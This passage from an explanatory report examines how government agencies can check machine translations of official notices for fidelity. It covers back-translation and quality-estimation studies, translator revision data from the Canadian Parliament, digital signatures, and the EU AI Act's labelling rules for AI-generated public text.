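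The argument for machine translation is simpler because many readers couldn't otherwise read the notice at all, though a label may make it a little less credible. The study of legislators' replies suggests how this might work, since even a labelled machine reply did far better than the automatic message people often get now. The OECD also finds that people who are satisfied with administrative services are more likely to trust the civil service, although this doesn't prove that better services cause the trust.

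None of these experiments used a translated notice, so the size of any gain is unknown. An agency could measure it by introducing translations in some districts a few months before others and surveying speakers of those languages in both groups of districts. It would also have to check the translations for accuracy, because a fluent mistranslation could raise trust as much as an accurate translation.

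## Which checks keep an official text faithful?

Before an agency publishes a machine translation, it can check it in several ways, from a quick search for missing numbers to a full revision by a translator. Take the invented council rule again:

> A tenant must report a lodger within 14 days, but is not liable for the surcharge if the lodger is a dependant.

Suppose the council uses software to translate this into Spanish, and the council's approved Spanish term for "dependant" is *persona a cargo*. The table shows how five checks would probably handle five possible errors, based on how each check works rather than on test results.

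| Error in the Spanish | Term list | Automatic comparison | Translating back | Quality estimation | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *puede* (may) for "must" | Misses it | Catches it | Shows "may" | Could easily miss it | Should catch it |
| "Not" is missing | Misses it | Catches it | Shows "is liable" | Could miss it | Should catch it |
| *familiar* (relative) for "dependant" | Catches it | Misses it | Shows "relative" | Could easily miss it | Catches it if they know the legal term |
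| 4 days for 14 | Misses it | Catches it | Shows "4 days" | Could miss it | Should catch it |
| Exemption left out | Catches it, because the term is missing | Catches it, because "not" is missing | Shows the gap | Probably catches it | Should catch it |

### Sorting texts by the harm an error could do

Few agencies have the resources to run every check on every text, so they must first decide how much checking each one needs. BIG Language's *AI in Government Language Access Programs* suggests three tiers: internal drafts at the bottom, public web pages and answers to common questions in the middle, and anything that affects rights, safety or money at the top. Qualified people would translate the texts in the top tier. The company sells human translation, but the principle is sensible and similar to Canada's review rule for high-impact texts.

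The type of document can be a poor guide to the possible harm, though. Virginia's vaccine line answered a common question, which suggests the middle tier, but it was also public health advice, which suggests the top one. It would be safer to ask what a reader might do after misunderstanding the text. A tenant who misunderstands the council's rule could miss a deadline or pay a surcharge they don't owe, so a translator should check the rule even though it is only one sentence long.

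Sorting also shows which texts an agency could translate before anyone needs them. The Chartered Institute of Linguists' *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* reports a 2025 discussion in which Federico Federici, a professor at University College London, called this "preventative translation". He argued that software may be the only option in an emergency, but that hospitals have no excuse for using it on consent forms they hand out every day. Stephen Hibbs, a doctor at the meeting, said that a nationally approved consent form for chemotherapy existed only in English and Welsh. Translating such a form in advance also gives the translator more time.

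### Term lists and automatic comparison

A term list pairs each fixed term with its approved translation. An agency can give the list to the translation software and then search the output for the approved terms. In the council's rule, the search would flag the sentence because the English has "dependant" but the Spanish doesn't have *persona a cargo*.

The list helps only with the terms on it. Official English is full of strings of nouns, such as "tenant surcharge exemption form", and no list can include every combination. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared three translation systems and two groups of people correcting their output. Errors in complex noun phrases were the most common type, both in the raw output of eTranslation, the European Commission's system, and in the texts that translators had corrected.

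Past translations show how terms fit into whole sentences. *A Longitudinal Study of the Adoption of Specialized MT Systems* (Simard, Leal-Wyss and colleagues, 2026) describes Hawkeye, a translation system that Canada's National Research Council trained only on parliamentary texts. These texts contain about 403 million words of English and 439 million of French. The council rebuilds Hawkeye three times a year, so the system can learn new terms, but it could also learn old mistakes left uncorrected in the archive.

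A program can check a translation automatically by listing the items whose meaning should stay the same and looking for each one in the output. Numbers and names are the simplest to check. For negations and words like "must" and "may", the program needs a table of equivalents, such as *debe* and *puede* in Spanish. The Chartered Institute of Linguists names numbers, proper names and negatives as common weak points of machine translation. In one example from Federici's research on cancer information, "Don't stay at home if you develop a fever" became "Do stay at home". A program that checked for negatives would have flagged this error, however natural the sentence sounded.

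Such a program will also raise false alarms. A good Spanish translation might say that the tenant is *exento* (exempt), which needs no "not", or write *catorce* instead of 14. Many languages also use two negatives where English uses one. A person therefore has to look at each warning, and may stop paying attention if most are false. None of these sources tested how many errors this check catches in official texts, so the case for it is based on what is known about machine errors.

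### Translating back into the source language

An official who can't read Spanish can have software translate the Spanish back into English and compare the two English texts. Virginia's *la vacuna no es necesaria* would probably have come back as "the vaccine is not necessary", and the health department could have seen the problem without a Spanish speaker. But the second translation can also hide an error in the first or add a new one. In Virginia's case, the phrase might have come back as "not required", because *necesaria* can also have that sense.

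Two experiments show how much this helps people who can't read the translation. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish to judge 20 translated sentences about COVID-19. Half were good enough to share and half were not, mostly because serious errors had been planted in them. Participants judged each sentence without help, then again with one of four aids.

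| Aid | Bad translations recognised | Good translations recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 73% |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 55% | 75% |
| A language model's explanation | 68% | 71% |
| Back-translation | 62% | 81% |
| Questions and answers | 69% | 85% |

For the last aid, a language model wrote questions about the English text and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. For the council's rule, a question might be "Does a tenant pay the surcharge if the lodger is a dependant?" If the Spanish translation had dropped the "not", the answers would be "no" and "yes", and the mismatch would be hard to overlook. This aid did better than plain back-translation, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants using it still accepted almost a third of the bad translations.

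The other experiment used real emergency department discharge instructions. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 28 sentences that Google Translate had translated into Chinese to 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a back-translation (35 doctors) or a quality-estimation label (30 doctors).

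Back-translation was much better than a label at exposing dangerous errors. Bilingual doctors considered the translation of "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" highly risky. Of the doctors who saw a back-translation, 91 per cent rejected the translation, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw a label. But only 31 per cent of those who saw a back-translation rejected a faulty translation of a warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin, perhaps because the English that came back looked fine.

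Doctors with labels made better decisions overall because they were more willing to accept good translations. For an official text, I would still give more weight to dangerous errors. If an official wrongly rejects a good translation, a translator spends a few minutes on it, but if the official accepts a harmful one, it may mislead thousands of readers.

### Quality estimation and the two missed translations

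Quality estimation is attractive because software can score thousands of translated pages without a human translation to compare them with. BIG Language warns that in one experiment, quality estimation missed two of nine medical translations that experts thought could cause harm. The company doesn't name the experiment, but the figures come from the study by Mehandru and colleagues.

Three bilingual doctors had judged nine of the 28 Chinese translations capable of causing moderate to life-threatening harm. A quality-estimation model from 2021 scored all 28 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers converted the scores into three labels.

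| Label | Translations | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning is consistent with the source | 14 | 2 |
| Most of the meaning is there | 10 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning is there | 4 | 2 |

The claim is accurate if "missed" means that a harmful translation got the best label. A hospital that held back only the sentences with the worst label would have given patients seven of the nine harmful translations. To stop all but two, it would have had to hold back half of the sentences, including five that the bilingual doctors had judged adequate. The worst label applied to scores below 0.072 and the best to scores above 0.101, so a tiny change in score could move a sentence between them.

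The experiment doesn't give a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose sentences that were likely to go wrong. The sample was also small, and two misses out of nine are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 60 per cent. Newer models may do better. Until an agency has tested a model on its own texts, it makes sense to use it only to decide which pages a translator should read first, with the translator still reading every page.

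### Do translators notice fluent errors?

A qualified translator who compares the two texts line by line can in principle catch every error in the table. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) compared three ways of translating hospital discharge instructions into Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali and Spanish: ChatGPT-4o alone, professional linguists alone, and ChatGPT-4o with linguists correcting its draft. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations. ChatGPT's uncorrected drafts did worst in Armenian and Somali, but the corrected drafts were comparable with the professional translations in all six languages, and often better.

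However, average ratings can hide a single missed "not". Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *QE4PE* by planting 13 critical errors in texts that 24 professional translators then corrected, working from English into Italian or Dutch. In one medical text, they removed the "no" from "No significant differences were found". In another, they replaced one enzyme's name with another's. The false sentences were grammatical, so translators could detect the errors only by comparing them with the English.

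Some translators worked on plain text, while others saw highlights on words that might be wrong. Those with highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of the planted errors. So even professionals with the source in front of them left in critical errors that highlights could have helped them find.

Most of the translators didn't think the highlights helped. Several found them distracting because they often marked words that were correct, and some ignored them. The Italian translators edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while the Dutch translators edited about a third less. An agency that adds highlights can't assume that its translators will react as another country's did.

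One highlighting method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages. It ran the translation system several times with small random changes and marked the words whose probabilities varied most. But the researchers had written these errors themselves, so the system may have given them unusually low probabilities. It could give much higher probabilities to its own mistakes, which are the ones an agency needs to find.

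#### The effect of deadlines

There is much less evidence on time pressure. Sarti and colleagues found no clear link between how fast translators worked and how much they improved the text. This is reassuring about naturally quick translators. But participants set their own pace over two weeks, so the study doesn't show what happens when a client wants hundreds of thousands of words within days, as the Canadian union says some do.

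An experiment could settle this by giving translators the same texts, with the same planted errors, and varying only the deadline. If the share of errors they caught fell sharply as deadlines tightened, an agency could work out how many words a day a reviser can check reliably. Until then, a rule that requires review but sets no limit on the reviser's workload depends partly on the untested assumption that revisers will have enough time to catch errors.

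### When translators can choose the machine's draft

The largest record of professionals working with machine drafts comes from the Parliament of Canada. The translators work for the Translation Bureau and used a system called Hawkeye, not the Bureau's newer GCtranslate. Simard and colleagues at the National Research Council analysed 286,858 records from House of Commons debates and committees between May 2023 and December 2025. Each record covers a passage of about 87 words.

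The translation window starts empty, and translators who want Hawkeye's draft have to insert it. They did so for 16 per cent of the text in the first month and 60 per cent in the last. Translators differed widely in the second half of 2025, when 44 per cent rarely or never used the drafts and 41 per cent used them almost all the time.

People who inserted Hawkeye's draft kept much of it. Their translations scored 73 for similarity to the draft, on a scale where 100 means identical wording, compared with 55 for translations by people who hadn't inserted it. Keeping the draft is efficient when it is right, but it also makes an error that reads fluently more likely to remain in the final translation.

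A second translator, called a reviser, then checks every debate and some committee texts. As far as the researchers know, revisers can't see which translations began with Hawkeye. Revisers made 5.9 edits per 100 words to those translations and 7.2 to the others. The gap was clear in 2023 and 2024, but in most months of 2025 it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The machine drafts therefore didn't create more work for revisers, which is good news for the Bureau. It is weaker evidence about meaning, for several reasons:

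- The count treats every edit alike. Changing "may" back to "must" counts the same as replacing a comma.
- Revisers can correct only what they notice. Fewer edits could mean that the draft was better or that its errors were harder to see.
- Translators chose whether to use Hawkeye, so those who did may have been more skilled or had easier texts.
- Some of the people who didn't insert Hawkeye's draft may have pasted in text from another tool, such as DeepL or GCtranslate, which the logs don't record.

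The logs don't provide the missing evidence on time pressure either. Debates must be ready by the next morning and committee texts have looser deadlines, but the number of edits isn't comparable because revisers check all the debates and leave most committee texts unchecked. Translators of debates were also slower to take up Hawkeye, so tight deadlines evidently didn't push them to use it at first.

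The researchers plan to study what kinds of changes revisers make. Those findings would be far more useful for judging faithfulness, because they could show how often revisers restore a lost "not" and whether they do so more often in machine drafts.

### Proof of who issued a text

A reader who receives a notice also needs to know whether the agency really issued it. A digital signature can prove this in three steps:

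1. The agency's software reduces the file to a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different hash.
2. The software combines the hash with a secret key that only the agency holds. The result is the signature.
3. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm that the agency signed this exact file.

The EU signs the electronic edition of its Official Journal, which has been the authentic edition since July 2013. A forger can copy the layout of a regulation but can't produce a valid signature without the key.

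A signature doesn't show whether a text means what it should. The 2014 regulation in the On Air Media case appeared in the signed Official Journal with the mistake in its Romanian version. The signature correctly showed that the EU had published those words. Similarly, if a language model changes the council's "must" to "may" and an official signs the file without noticing, the signature will still be valid.

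Signatures also help only if people check them, and a screenshot doesn't include one. A public register is more useful for checking screenshots. The agency publishes the authoritative version of every notice on its own website, where readers can look it up. A driver in Hangzhou who saw the fake traffic notice could have searched such a register and found no match. This works only if the register is complete and up to date and readers reach the real website. The criminals who copied the FBI's complaint page could copy a register too, so it's safer to type the address or use a saved link.

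The register should also state whether a translation has legal force and link to the version that does. A bilingual reader could then compare the two, and an agency that found a mistake could correct the entry and show the date of the change.

The European Commission (2026) explains in its July guidelines that the marks the EU AI Act requires on AI-generated content give information on how the content was made, "not on who created the content". The marks therefore don't show whether a text is official. A genuine tax notice that an official drafted with a model may carry a mark that a forgery written without AI lacks.

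### The EU's labelling rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, including public services, health and safety. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* confirms the date. National authorities enforce the rule alongside the Commission's AI Office, which covers the systems it supervises, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which covers the EU's own institutions.

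A 2026 amendment caused some confusion about the start date because it postponed a different duty, the Article 50(2) requirement that companies providing AI systems add marks that software can read. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm COBALT, explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, states that the delay didn't apply to the Act's other transparency duties. Both deadlines have now passed.

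An agency doesn't have to label an AI-generated text if someone has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. In the European Commission's example, a weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning must label it unless both conditions are met. An AI-generated safety warning needs no label if a public official approves it before it goes out and the civil protection agency takes responsibility for it.

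The Commission requires the review to be a deliberate examination of the substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge, who must at least check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies. An official who has the council's rule checked and then asks a chatbot to make it friendlier would need to have it checked again or add a label.

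The rule doesn't cover internal documents or private correspondence, so a machine-written letter to one benefit claimant would probably need no label, even though an error could cost that person money. The rule also wouldn't cover the guidance for benefits officers in the Canadian example.

The Commission treats translations differently in its rules for marks that software can read and for visible labels. Summaries and substantial rewrites need a software-readable mark, but the Commission lists AI translation with spelling corrections as a minor alteration that doesn't change the meaning. That is too optimistic, as Virginia's vaccine line shows. For the visible label, the Commission lists a translated article as exempt because a human has reviewed the translation, which implies that an unreviewed one may need a label.

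The guidelines call for reviewers who know the subject, but don't require translation reviewers to read both languages. A Spanish-speaking doctor could therefore approve Virginia's line as medically reasonable without seeing the English.
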